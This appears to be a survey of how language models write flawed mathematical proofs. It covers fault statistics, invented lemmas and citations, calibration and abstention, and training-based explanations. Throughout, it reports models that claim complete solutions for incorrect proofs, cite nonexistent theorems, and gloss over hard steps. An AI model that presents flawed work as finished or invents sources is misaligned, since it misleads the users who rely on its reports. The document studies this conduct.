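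Euclid's proof of the triangle inequality avoids circular reasoning. It extends AB beyond B to a point D with BD = BC. Triangle BCD is isosceles, so its angles at C and D are equal. Because B lies between A and D, angle BCD is only part of angle ACD. The angle at C in triangle ACD is therefore larger than the angle at D. The longer side is opposite the larger angle, so AD is longer than AC. Since AD = AB + BC, it follows that AB + BC > AC. The argument relies on the order of A, B and D, but the construction guarantees it.

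### How common each kind is

Petrov and colleagues recorded the first error in each failed USAMO attempt and found that flawed logic was the most common type. O3-mini in particular often labeled essential steps trivial.

Guo and colleagues used finer categories. Ten models, mostly from the first half of 2025, tried each of the 200 problems once. A preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the proofs and could assign several faults to a single proof. The researchers then repeated the grading with GPT-5. The table covers all subjects and gives the share of failed proofs with each fault, averaged over the ten models.

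| Fault | Meaning | Gemini as grader | GPT-5 as grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete proof | An essential part is missing | 54% | 74% |
| Logic violation | A step breaks a rule of logic or algebra | 44% | 48% |
| Vague argument | Intuition, a picture or "obvious" replaces a reason | 32% | 64% |
| Hidden assumption | A theorem's conditions remain unproved | 28% | 65% |
| Invalid construction | An object cannot exist or lacks a required property | 8% | 15% |
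| Over-generalization | A few cases stand in for all | 7% | 16% |
| Boundary neglect | The proof ignores extreme cases | 7% | 13% |
| Circular reasoning | The conclusion serves as a premise | 5% | 3% |
| Transformation error | The proof establishes a different or weaker claim | 3% | 11% |
| Wrong division | Cases are missing or overlap | 1% | 4% |
| Other | | 13% | 11% |

The graders nearly agree on logic violations and circular reasoning but differ by a factor of two on vague arguments and hidden assumptions. This is understandable, because whether a step breaks a rule is usually a matter of fact, while how much justification a proof needs depends partly on the reader. Human graders checked 240 of Gemini's verdicts and mostly agreed, but they judged only whether each proof was right or wrong, not the type of fault. Gemini was also sometimes too strict. It marked one proof about divisibility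 by 11 as incomplete for using standard rules of arithmetic that the problem had not listed.

The models failed in different ways. With Gemini as grader, 64% of o3's failed proofs and 71% of o4-mini's contained a logic violation, while only about 30% of either model's were incomplete. Of Qwen3's failed proofs, 35% contained a logic violation and 82% were incomplete. GPT-5's grades show the same contrast. A failed proof from o3 or o4-mini was therefore more likely than one from Qwen3 to be complete but contain a false step, which is harder for a reader to notice than a missing part.

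Geometry had the lowest average success rate of the nine subjects, 20%, according to Gemini. According to GPT-5, the rate was 29%, slightly above number theory and probability. The researchers also forbade coordinates in the geometry problems, which removed the method that models of that period handled best, so these figures are weak evidence of how geometry compares with other subjects when models can choose their own method.

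Telling a model to look for such faults made little difference. Guo and colleagues told three of the models to check every step, to justify everything rigorously, or to do both. Overall success rates changed by between −4.5 and +4.5 percentage points, which could be chance in a set of 200 problems. A newer model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, did better without special instructions. It solved 66.5% of the problems by Gemini's grading and 76% by GPT-5's, compared with 59.5% and 57.5% for the best of the original ten.

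A right answer can still hide a bad derivation, at least when a small model writes it. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*, Yue and Qu (2026) had a version of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, attempt hard calculation problems 16 times each. For 195 problems on which the model got the right number at least once, they selected one solution with that number and had GPT-5.4 judge the reasoning without knowing the correct answer. GPT-5.4 found 12 derivations supported and 181 refuted, and was uncertain about two. Human reviewers agreed with all 20 verdicts they examined. Misreading a diagram cannot explain the errors, because the model received all the given relations in words, including those shown only in the diagram. But a reference solver had failed on most of the problems in the set, and the model was far weaker than the leading ones, so leading models probably produce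 flawed derivations at a much lower rate.

Stronger models can still miss an invalid step when they grade someone else's proof. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a study of how well models grade university-level mathematics, describes a task that asks for a rotationally symmetric Venn diagram made of congruent convex polygons. No such diagram exists for six polygons. It would have 15 regions that lie inside exactly two polygons, and rotating it by 60° would have to permute those regions in groups of six, but 15 is not a multiple of 6. A model claimed to prove that the diagrams exist by asserting that a small perturbation of the shapes would produce them. One model grader gave this proof 0.9 out of 1 and praised its rigorous construction. Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview recognised that the figure was impossible but still gave the proof half marks.

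## Invented lemmas and citations

Most of the invalid steps described so far are errors in a model's own deductions, but a proof can also fail because it relies on an invented result. An invented result is a lemma, theorem or citation that a proof presents as established although it is false, does not exist, or does not match its source.

### A false copy of Newton's theorem

The following is a constructed example; no model produced it. Some quadrilaterals have an inscribed circle, which touches all four sides. The centre of this circle is called the incentre. According to Newton's theorem, the incentre lies on the line through the midpoints of the two diagonals, unless the quadrilateral is a rhombus.

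The theorem has a short proof by areas. Let ABCD be the quadrilateral, S its area, I its incentre and r the radius of the circle. The two tangents from each corner to the circle are equally long, and adding these lengths gives AB + CD = BC + DA. The triangles IAB and ICD both have height r, so their areas add up to r(AB + CD)/2, which is half of S. If M is the midpoint of AC, the areas of MAB and MCD also add up to half of S, because MAB is half of CAB and MCD is half of ACD. The same is true for N, the midpoint of BD.

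A point and a fixed side form a triangle whose area is a linear expression in the point's coordinates, if the area counts as negative when the point is beyond the side. The points where the two areas add up to S/2 therefore form a straight line, unless the sum is the same everywhere, which happens only in a parallelogram. A parallelogram with an inscribed circle is a rhombus. In every other case, I, M and N lie on one line.

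A cyclic quadrilateral is one whose corners all lie on one circle, and the centre of that circle is its circumcentre. A plausible but false version of the theorem is that the circumcentre of a cyclic quadrilateral lies on the line through the midpoints of the diagonals. The quadrilateral with corners (3, 4), (−4, 3), (3, −4) and (4, 3), in that order, is a counterexample. All four corners are 5 units from (0, 0), so that is the circumcentre. The midpoints of the diagonals are (3, 0) and (0, 3), and the line through them, x + y = 3, does not pass through (0, 0).

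The copy is nearly always false. The line from a circle's centre to the midpoint of a chord is perpendicular to the chord. If the centre lay on one line with M and N, the midpoints of the diagonals, both diagonals would be perpendicular to that line and therefore parallel, but they cross. The copy is true only when a diagonal passes through the centre, which is then its midpoint. Cyclic kites and rectangles have such a diagonal, so a writer who tries only those shapes will find no counterexample.

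### Five cases and how to check them

| Case | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| False lemma | The circumcentre version of Newton's theorem | Look for a counterexample |
| True lemma without proof | Newton's theorem, stated with no name and no reason | Prove it or find it in a book |
| Real theorem outside its conditions | Newton's theorem, applied to a quadrilateral with no inscribed circle | Find the line of the proof that establishes each condition |
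| Real source without the claimed result | A textbook that proves Newton's theorem, cited for the circumcentre version | Open the source and compare the statements |
| Source that does not exist | A made-up paper, cited for either version | Search for the title and the authors |

A true lemma stated without proof is a gap rather than an invention, but it belongs in the table because a reader cannot tell it from a false lemma without checking.

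Whether a lemma is true and whether its source exists need separate checks, since a proof can cite an imaginary paper for a true theorem, or cite a real paper in support of a false one. Even a real paper may not state the lemma as the proof does. *QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes proofs for open research problems and, as one of its checks, compares the exact statement in the cited source with the proof.

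A failed search does not show that a source is imaginary, because the work may be obscure. Dekoninck and colleagues told their judges to mark a proof incorrect if it cited a source or theorem that an online search did not immediately turn up, but to accept anything with a Wikipedia article. This rule puts the burden on the writer, though it occasionally rejects a proof that cites something real but little known.

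A writer can fairly use an unproved lemma if they mark it as a conjecture. "If the circumcentre lies on this line, the claim follows" can be a valid deduction even when the circumcentre lies elsewhere, and the reader can see exactly what remains to be proved. This doesn't mislead anyone, though it would lose marks in an olympiad because the proof is incomplete.

### Invented facts on 455 shortlist problems

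In *Brains vs. Bytes* (April 2025), Mahdavi, Daliri and colleagues classified the errors that five models made on 455 problems from the IMO shortlists of 2009 to 2023, including 116 in geometry. The models were OpenAI's o1, o1-mini and o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. The seven evaluators were former national olympiad medallists or people who had, or were working towards, a relevant doctorate.

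Nearly every solution failed. DeepSeek-R1 did best, with 3.8% of its solutions correct, and o1-mini and Gemini 2.0 had no correct solutions. On the problems that ask for a definite answer, DeepSeek-R1 gave the right answer 63.2% of the time, but none of those solutions was correct throughout.

The evaluators labelled each flawed solution with one or more of six fallacies:

- Inventing wrong facts: citing or making up theorems, definitions or facts that do not exist.
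- Proposal without verification: putting forward a method with no argument that it works.
- Begging the question, or circular reasoning.
- Proof by example.
- Solution by trial and error: testing guesses without ruling out the alternatives.
- Serious calculation mistakes.

Inventing wrong facts was the most frequent fallacy in four of the five models and the second most frequent in the other. Mahdavi and colleagues conjecture that this results from training that rewarded final answers.

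The label covers more than made-up theorems with names. In one of the study's examples, n blocks each weigh at least 1 and have a total weight of 2n. The problem is to prove that for any r between 0 and 2n − 2, some selection of blocks weighs between r and r + 2. The model asserted that any two different totals must be at least 1 apart because every block weighs at least 1. Blocks of 1, 1.5, 2 and 3.5 are a counterexample, since the first two differ by only 0.5. The assertion wouldn't have helped even if it were true, because the proof needs neighbouring totals to be close together. This false lemma has no name or citation, and a different grader might have called it an ordinary invalid step. The study's top ranking for invented facts therefore does not mean that models mostly failed by citing imaginary theorems.

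Mahdavi and colleagues also constructed an example closer to the usual idea of an invention. A false proof that the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit cites a nonexistent "Harmonic Square Root Theorem", according to which the first n terms add up to about 2√n + 0.58. For the first hundred terms, the formula gives 20.6, but the sum is about 5.2. Like the false copy of Newton's theorem, this invention resembles something true, because 2√n plus a constant correctly approximates the similar sum 1 + 1/√2 + 1/√3 + ….

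The fallacies of invented facts, unverified proposals and circular reasoning were more common in geometry than in other subjects. Mahdavi and colleagues say this is because more geometry problems can be solved only by logical statements, not by algebra. This is plausible, because a synthetic proof consists largely of appeals to theorems and so has more places for a false one than an algebraic proof does. However, coordinates turn many geometry problems into algebra, and models of that period often used them, so the difference must depend on the model's method as well as the subject.

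The comparison also doesn't separate the subject from the kind of question. Across the whole set, invented facts and unverified proposals were more common on problems without a final answer, and nearly all shortlist geometry problems ask for a proof. Geometry could therefore show more of both even if models produced them no more often there than on proof problems in algebra. Separating the two explanations would require comparing geometry only with proof problems from other subjects, but the study breaks down its results by subject and by kind of question, not by both at once.

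### Gemini 2.5 Pro's references

Petrov and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro's solutions to the 2025 USAMO often cited theorems and papers that the researchers could not trace, especially on problems the model failed to solve. All four of its attempts at Problem 6 contained such references. Problem 6 is about fair division rather than geometry in the usual sense. There are m cupcakes arranged in a circle and n people, each of whom can divide the circle into n groups of neighbouring cupcakes so that every group is worth at least 1 to that person. The task is to prove that the cupcakes can be shared out so that everyone gets a value of at least 1.

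One attempt relied on a "Fair Partition Lemma" and cited two sources for it, with authors, years and theorem numbers. Nobody could find either source, and one of the titles contained an emoji. The lemma would settle the problem at once, because it is the same claim without the condition that each group consists of neighbours. Without that condition the claim is false, and researchers in fair division have found counterexamples with three people. Petrov and colleagues suspect that Gemini had internet access during training, so it produces a convincing citation when it cannot look something up.

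A second habit involved a real source, problem G8 from the 2004 IMO shortlist. Gemini 2.5 Pro cited this geometry problem in more than 15 of its 878 proofs in the Open Proof Corpus, or about 2%, often while working on problems that had nothing to do with geometry. Dekoninck and colleagues saw no other model do this.

One case involves a problem from the 2018 European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad in which contestants in a queue pay a euro each time they move forward. Gemini substituted one equation into another, got an identity, and wrote that this did not help. It then turned to an argument about the sum of the contestants' positions, which it attributed to the "solution notes" for G8.

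According to the judges, the model consistently produced these citations when it appeared to be stuck. This suggests that it cites a result in place of a missing step, where an appeal to an existing result is a likely continuation of the text.

But the timing does not prove this. The judges inferred from the written solution that the model was stuck, and they had more reason to look up an odd reference where the argument was failing than where it was going well. The cases also do not show how often Gemini got stuck without citing anything, which was probably far more common. A better test would be to stop the proof just before the citation, supply the missing step, and see whether the citation disappears. Even a clear result would not explain why the model chose G8.

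### Research mathematics in 2026

Most of the recent evidence comes from research problems, where a proof normally relies on the literature. In February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues published *First Proof*, which contains ten questions from their own work whose answers had never been public. GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think struggled with many of them when given one attempt. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (Banerjee and Bhattacharjee, 2026) classifies the errors described by the mathematicians who wrote the questions.

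Several attempts at a question in algebraic topology attributed non-existent lemmas to the mathematicians Hill, Hopkins and Ravenel, and at least one apparently made up an entire paper. Another question asks whether two probability measures are equivalent, meaning that they assign probability zero to the same sets, and the correct answer is no. The model started from the false claim that one of them is equivalent to a simpler, third measure, called this a "fundamental result", and reasoned correctly from there. Checking citations could not have caught the error because the model gave no reference for the claim.

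Banerjee and Bhattacharjee then examined eight proofs by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model from 2025, on three of the questions. All eight were wrong. Of their 22 citations, 16 matched real papers, and none of the other six proved to be fabricated. However, the matching was lenient enough to accept a paper by "J. H. Ravenel", whose initials are D. C. Every proof contained at least one essential claim with no justification. A search for phrases such as "well-known", followed by a second model's verdict, caught such claims in only four of the proofs. The other four contained no such phrase and applied a real theorem or formula where its conditions weren't met. Eight proofs by one model are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that a proof with genuine references can still depend on a false lemma.

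Stronger systems had similar trouble in the second round of First Proof, in June 2026. For *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues had expert referees judge 39 solutions by ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three academic systems. The referees repeatedly found solutions that treated routine parts in meticulous detail and passed over the hardest step. Some solutions called that step a "standard argument", and others cited a paper that does not contain the result. The academic systems tried to check their citations but missed many errors. Several solutions to one problem also copied wording and even labels from an earlier paper by the problem's author without citing it.

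A model can find the right paper and still describe it incorrectly. In a case from *QEDBENCH*, OpenAI's o3-deep-research found an existing result relevant to a research-level question in discrete mathematics. A human expert found signs that the model's explanation of the paper's ideas was wrong and gave it a quarter of the marks.

An and colleagues come closest to reporting how often strong models of 2026 invent lemmas. Without citation checks, they found errors in "a high percentage" of the citations that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 gave in research proofs. They give no number, and the errors include wrong attributions and non-existent web addresses as well as made-up theorems, so we can't tell how many of the lemmas were false. With all checks in place, their system accepted 17 of 214 proofs written by GPT-5.5, and experts agreed with all 17 verdicts. A sample of 17 is still compatible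 with a true error rate of up to about 16% among accepted proofs, and the result reflects every check, not only the one for citations.

Invented references have also reached the scientific literature. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from many sciences and conservatively estimated that 146,932 citations in 2025 alone referred to works that do not exist. Human authors submitted those papers, so the figure depends on how often they failed to check references as well as how often models invented them.

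An invented lemma is much easier to catch in a formal proof. *Construction-Verification* (2026) tests models in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. One problem is to prove that the convex hull of a set, the smallest convex set that contains it, is the intersection of all convex sets containing the original set. A model answered with a single line that cited a theorem called `convexHull_eq_sInter`. Lean rejected the proof because its mathematical library has no theorem of that name, although the library does contain the same fact under a name that differs by one letter.

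## What it means for a flawed proof to be confident

A flawed proof can be confident in several ways. It may use assured wording or claim to be complete. The model may also state a high probability that the proof is right, or its other outputs may imply one. These kinds of confidence can occur separately, so evidence about one does not establish whether the others are present.

### Four kinds of confidence

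Tone depends on wording, so "it follows that" sounds more assured than "perhaps". A claim of completeness concerns the whole text, as when a proof ends with "this completes the proof". A proof can sound assured while claiming only part of the result, as in "I can prove this only when C lies inside the circle, and I have no argument for the other case".

A stated probability is a number the model gives for its confidence, such as "I am 90% sure". The position paper *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that this number is only more generated text, because a model learns how people express confidence, not how often they are right when they do. That is a good reason for suspicion, but the number may still be informative, and researchers can check by comparing it with how often the model is right.

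An implied probability comes from how often a model gives an answer across many outputs. If a model calculates an angle ten times and gets 40° seven times, its outputs imply a probability of about 70% for 40°. This doesn't work directly for a whole proof, since every attempt ends with the conclusion that the problem states, but it can work for a single step. Suppose a model's proof assumes, as o3-mini's did, that C lies outside the circle AFP. If the same model answered "outside" in only four of ten separate trials, its outputs would imply a probability of 40% for the assumption, although the proof treats it as certain.

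The network also computes a probability for each token, but this measures how likely the wording is, not whether the statement is true. A false sentence can be a likely continuation. Any one version of a correct proof can be very improbable because there are so many ways to word it.

In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) had models write proofs in a simple formal logic that a program can check. Models often made a wrong inference in a proof but rejected the same inference when they saw it on its own. Even the best models did this. A step in a proof is therefore poor evidence of how the model would judge that step separately.

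### Calibration and abstention

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right. Suppose it writes 20 proofs and gives ten of them a 90% chance of being correct and the other ten a 40% chance. It is calibrated if nine of the first ten and four of the others are correct. If only five of the first ten are correct, it is overconfident about those by 40 percentage points.

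A calibrated model may still not help a reader choose which proofs to trust. In the calibrated case above, 13 of the 20 proofs are correct, so a model that gave every proof a 65% chance of being correct would also be calibrated. That model would rate the correct and flawed proofs the same.

Abstention means declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (2026) also counts a response as abstention if it expresses high uncertainty or points out a problem with the question. For a proof, the most useful way to abstain is to state what has been proved and what is missing.

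*Audit-of-Understanding* (2025) gives a rule for when a model should abstain. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right answer, and λ for abstaining, where λ is between 0 and 1. The model should abstain when its probability of being right is 1 − λ or less. With λ = 0.3, it should submit a proof only if the proof has more than a 70% chance of being correct.

For example, if five proofs have chances of 90%, 80%, 50%, 30% and 10% of being correct, submitting all of them has an expected penalty of 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.7 + 0.9 = 2.4. Submitting the first two and abstaining on the rest has an expected penalty of 0.1 + 0.2 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.2, half as much. But the rule only works with accurate probabilities. An overconfident model that put all five chances above 70% would submit everything.

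The right value of λ depends on the setting. An olympiad gives no marks for a blank page or a worthless proof, so a contestant loses nothing by bluffing. Training that scores answers the same way would also reward guessing. In research, however, someone who builds on a false lemma can lose weeks of work.

### What a reader can infer from tone

Mathematicians conventionally write proofs in an assured style. They settle their doubts before they publish, and the finished text says "hence" rather than "I am fairly sure that". A correct proof and a flawed one can therefore read alike. Compare two sentences about a triangle's circumcentre:

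- "Triangle ABC is acute, so its circumcentre clearly lies inside it."
- "Triangle ABC is isosceles, so its circumcentre clearly lies inside it."

The first is true. The second is false if the angle between the equal sides is 120°, for instance. Their tone is identical.

In the first sentence, "clearly" replaces a short reason. Because the angle at A is acute, the circumcentre is on the same side of BC as A, and the same argument works for the other two sides. The word is harmless if the reader can supply such a reason in a line or two from what the proof has already established. Otherwise, the proof has a gap there, and if there is a counterexample, the step is invalid.

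"It is easy to show" is normal at a routine step but suspicious at the step that makes the problem hard. Abouzaid and colleagues' referees sometimes found an appeal to "standard arguments" at that harder step. Dekoninck and colleagues told models to explain every step and to say clearly if they were unsure of one or could not prove it, so the word "trivial" in one of those proofs is stronger evidence of a gap than it would be in a textbook.

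A proof without such phrases can still contain unjustified claims. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee examined eight proofs and traced the failure of each to unjustified claims. They propose that a system should derive each essential claim, support it with a checked source, or mark it as unverified. If models did this reliably, unmarked claims would deserve more trust than they do now.

Clear writing is not a sign of correctness either. Petrov and colleagues' graders found that o3-mini and o1-pro generally presented their solutions clearly and logically, but these models averaged only 0.9 and 1.2 points out of 42. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 10.3 despite serious presentation problems, sometimes leaving its working in the proof. Petrov and colleagues suggest that OpenAI trained its models to write coherently, which may have made the proofs easier to read without making them correct.

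A confident tone can be justified for each step of a proof but not for the proof as a whole. If a proof has 20 steps, each with an independent 98% chance of being valid, the chance that all of them are valid is about 67%.

### Claims of success in 2025

In the 264 USAMO attempts that Petrov and colleagues collected in 2025, the models almost always claimed to have a complete solution. Two attempts by o3 were the notable exceptions. The researchers say that human contestants, by contrast, usually know whether they have solved a problem, but they base this on their experience of olympiads and did not test any contestants.

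Dekoninck and colleagues counted admissions of failure in a much larger sample, the more than 1,700 incorrect solutions in the Open Proof Corpus. In only 114 of these did the model admit that it could not solve the problem, even though the models had been told that admitting uncertainty was "much preferable" to making incorrect claims. All but five of the 114 came from o3, and even o3 was more likely to give an incorrect proof than to admit failure.

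These numbers show that a claim of success was weak evidence that a proof was correct. About 43% of the proofs in the whole corpus were correct. Suppose that models claim success for every correct proof and for 93% of incorrect ones, roughly the rate in the sample. Then a proof presented as successful has a 45% chance of being correct, barely above the 43% for all proofs. An admission of failure is much more informative, because it almost certainly means that the text is not a complete proof.

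O3 admitted some of its failures, but the rest of its work was still not dependable. On the corpus problems with final answers, it reached correct answers through faulty reasoning far more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which hardly ever admitted failure.

### Stated probabilities in 2026

Language models' stated probabilities were still often far too high in 2026. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to give a probability for each. The conjectures were in geometric analysis, which studies curved spaces with differential equations. The model then worked on them for about three weeks. The researchers excluded 13, mostly because they were already solved or badly stated. The model's probabilities for the other 87 implied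 about 54 solutions, but it found nine.

| Stated probability | Problems | Average stated | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The model's probabilities were badly calibrated but useful for ranking. In a random pair of one solved and one unsolved problem, the solved one had the higher probability about 71% of the time. According to Khaitan and colleagues, the model repeatedly treated a plausible reduction as a full proof. For example, it reduced the problem it had rated at 90% to a set of inequalities that it could not prove.

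The design probably exaggerates the overconfidence, because a list of problems that a model rates highly will tend to include those it overrates. There were also only nine successes, and several used the same idea. Most importantly, the model gave these probabilities before it started work, so they are forecasts of finding a proof, not judgements of a finished one. People are poor at such forecasts too, and Khaitan and colleagues note that mathematicians often spend years on problems with no end in sight.

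Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring confidence in a finished proof. For *TCSAlgBench*, they asked models to prove 398 theorems from recent papers in theoretical computer science and to state their confidence while writing each proof. GPT-5.5 judged whether the proofs were correct. The typical gap between stated confidence and the rate of accepted proofs was about 19 percentage points for GPT-5.5 at its "xhigh" effort setting and 4 points for the newer GPT-5.6 Sol at the same setting. But GPT-5.6 Sol's gap was about 11 points at both a lower and a higher setting, so the improvement is not consistent.

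Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had the smallest gaps, about 2 points, but only about 2% of its proofs passed. Yang and colleagues warn that a model could get gaps this small by giving nearly every proof a very low probability, even if it couldn't tell which few were correct. If Opus 4.8 did this, it was writing proofs that it rated as almost certain to fail, and a reader who saw only the proofs would not have known about that rating.

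Arkoudas and Batzoglou also asked models to state their confidence while filling in missing steps in chains of equations. Many models were poorly calibrated, and overconfidence was especially marked. Arkoudas and Batzoglou conclude that a simple rule, such as trusting only answers above a certain confidence, would be unreliable.

### Do newer models report that they are stuck?

Some 2026 systems report failure, at least when they are designed to. In the study by Khaitan and colleagues, the model recorded partial progress on 75 of the 87 problems without claiming a proof. The procedure required the model to write down the smallest remaining obstacle and a separate copy of the model to check any claimed solution. With these requirements, the model's reports of what it had achieved were mostly accurate, even though it had badly overestimated its chances.

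Aletheia, a research agent that Google DeepMind built on its Gemini model, can also give up. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes how two versions of the agent tried the ten research problems of the first First Proof round. Both offered solutions to the same six problems. On the other four, they either reported "No solution found" or produced nothing within the time limit. Most of the experts consulted judged four of one version's solutions correct and five of the other's, so each version still claimed to have solved at least one problem that it had not. One of the abstentions occurred only because a final check rejected a proof the agent had written.

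Ordinary use can look quite different. *Solutions to Five Challenge Problems in Enumerative and Algorithmic Combinatorics* (2026), an account of research done with an AI system, describes the system's failures as "not silences but fluent, plausible, incorrect output". This is one user's experience, but it suggests that the problem still existed in August 2026.

Abstentions can be mistaken too. *Prove What You Can* (2026) tests small models on logic puzzles, some of which have no provable answer. The rate of claiming a proof for those puzzles was 8.3% in one collection, 7.4% in another and 0.3% in a third. On one puzzle that did have a proof, a model got the first of five steps right, then stopped and reported that nothing followed. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) describes a model that proved a statement when "Unknown" was not among the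 possible answers but chose "Unknown" when it was. An abstention may therefore reflect the wording of the question rather than the model's ability.

In October and November 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis found large differences in how often language models guess instead of abstaining on questions of fact. If an incorrect proof counts as a guess when it includes no admission of failure, more than 93% of the incorrect solutions in the Open Proof Corpus sample were guesses.

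However, proving a theorem takes more than recalling facts. A model that admits when it does not know a fact might cite fewer invented theorems, but it could know every theorem in a proof and still misjudge whether point C lies inside a circle.

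## Explanations from training: imitating proofs and being rewarded for answers

Both main stages of training could teach a language model to write flawed proofs. In the first, the model learns to predict existing text, including published proofs, which rarely show the author getting stuck. In the second, reinforcement learning has often rewarded right answers regardless of the steps that led to them.

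### Imitating finished proofs

The argument from imitation has three premises:

- The proofs in the training text are mostly finished and assured, and few failed attempts appear in print.
- Training rewards the model for giving a high probability to whatever usually comes next.
- When a model lacks the lemma it needs, a sentence that looks like a lemma is still a more likely continuation than an admission that the proof is stuck.

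For example, suppose a lemma follows the words "By a well-known lemma" 999 times out of 1,000 in the training text, but the model has no information about which of 50 lemmas is the right one for the proof. The best prediction gives each lemma a probability of about 2%. A proof sampled from that prediction will almost always contain a properly worded lemma, but it will be the wrong one about 98% of the time.

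Training by imitation is designed to reward a model for predicting text. The standard penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual text, so truth affects the penalty only to the extent that true sentences are more common than false ones.

Models learn from the finished proofs in journals and textbooks, but also from forums, where people post half-finished and mistaken solutions. For *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) collected olympiad problems from the Art of Problem Solving forums and from official solutions, and had to filter out questionable problem statements, solutions that contradicted one another, and reference proofs with substantial logical gaps. A model can therefore also pick up invalid steps by copying them.

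Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to cite untraceable papers when it seemed to be stuck, which fits the premise about missing lemmas. But nearly all the admissions of failure in the Open Proof Corpus came from OpenAI's o3. All the models in the corpus first learned to predict text, so later training or the way a model works must also affect how likely it is to admit failure.

Qu and colleagues also ran something close to an experiment on imitation. They trained a small model on 7,500 proofs, and the reasoning behind them, from DeepSeekMath-V2, a far larger model that specialises in olympiad proofs. They included incorrect proofs because these might still teach something about proof writing. The small model's scores on two sets of proof problems rose from about 20% to 39.5% on one and 33.3% on the other. But it also learned the superficial form of a long proof. No training example was longer than 45,000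 tokens, yet the model often wrote hundreds of thousands, especially when a proof was failing, and repeated itself or digressed until it ran out of space.

### Why accurate prediction still produces errors

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) formalise the argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They show that a model that has learned to predict text well will produce some plausible falsehoods, or hallucinations, even if its training text contains no errors. Their proof connects writing valid statements with the simpler task of recognising them.

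Let V be the set of valid responses and E the set of plausible but wrong ones, and write |V| and |E| for their sizes. Any language model can serve as a classifier if we count a response as valid when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Test this classifier on a mixture in which half the responses come from the training text, and so are valid, and half are random members of E. If it misclassifies a share m of them, then

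rate of wrong responses ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here δ measures a kind of miscalibration, the difference between how often the model produces responses above the threshold and how often such responses occur in the training text.

The proof splits 2m into the share of the training text that the classifier rejects and the share of E that it accepts. Each accepted member of E has a probability above 1/|E|, so the model writes accepted wrong responses at least as often as their share of E. The model also writes rejected responses at a rate within δ of their share of the training text. Valid responses contribute at most |V|/|E| to that rate, and wrong responses contribute the rest. Adding the rates of accepted and rejected wrong responses gives the inequality.

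The bound can be very close to the true error rate. Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. Only one date is right, so |E| is 364, and each date's probability is just below the threshold. The classifier therefore rejects every date, which makes m one half and δ zero. The bound is then 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%, and the model's true error rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

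Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is usually small after the first stage of training. If a model gave its more probable responses too much or too little probability overall, rescaling them would improve its predictions, so training tends to remove the discrepancy. A model that answered only what it could look up or calculate, and otherwise wrote "I don't know", would make no errors. But it would predict ordinary text badly, so the first stage does not produce it.

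The theory also gives a rough minimum error rate for facts that follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) contains an earlier version of this result and mentions references to non-existent articles as a typical hallucination.

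### From facts to proof steps

The argument also applies well to invented citations. No rule determines which author proved a given lemma or what number it has in a paper, and many such details appear only once or twice in print. A model that has not memorised them cannot work them out, much as it cannot work out a stranger's birthday.

A proof step is different because the earlier steps determine whether it follows. Kalai and colleagues discuss a similar case, counting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, but the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and correctly counted one. Kalai and colleagues attribute V3's errors to a poor model for the task rather than to missing facts. Whether C lies inside the circle AFP is a question of this kind, because a model can answer it by calculating the power of C.

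Models can also learn to recognise invalid proofs through practice, whereas practice cannot teach them a person's unrecorded birthday. Dekoninck and colleagues trained a small model on human verdicts from the Open Proof Corpus, and its accuracy in judging new proofs rose from 70.7% to 83.8%. The new proofs came from the same kinds of competition as the training examples, which may have helped.

The inequality still applies even when a step can be checked, because the classifier in the theorem consists of the model's own probabilities, with no time set aside for a calculation. If those probabilities don't distinguish valid steps from invalid ones, the model will write invalid ones, however easy they would be to check. Kalai and colleagues prove that, for questions with two possible answers, such as "inside" or "outside", a model's error rate is at least the lowest misclassification rate any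 model of its type can achieve.

Putting a measured grading accuracy into the formula would be a mistake. GPT-5 judged 89.3% of the test proofs correctly in the study by Dekoninck and colleagues, but it could reason before each verdict, and the wrong proofs were written by models, not drawn at random from E. The theory explains why some errors are to be expected but does not predict how many proofs will fail.

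A proof can be easy to check but very hard to find. Kalai and colleagues discuss a similar problem, decrypting a message without the key, where "I don't know" is a valid response. A model that cannot find a proof could also admit it, so the problem's difficulty does not by itself explain a false proof.

### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

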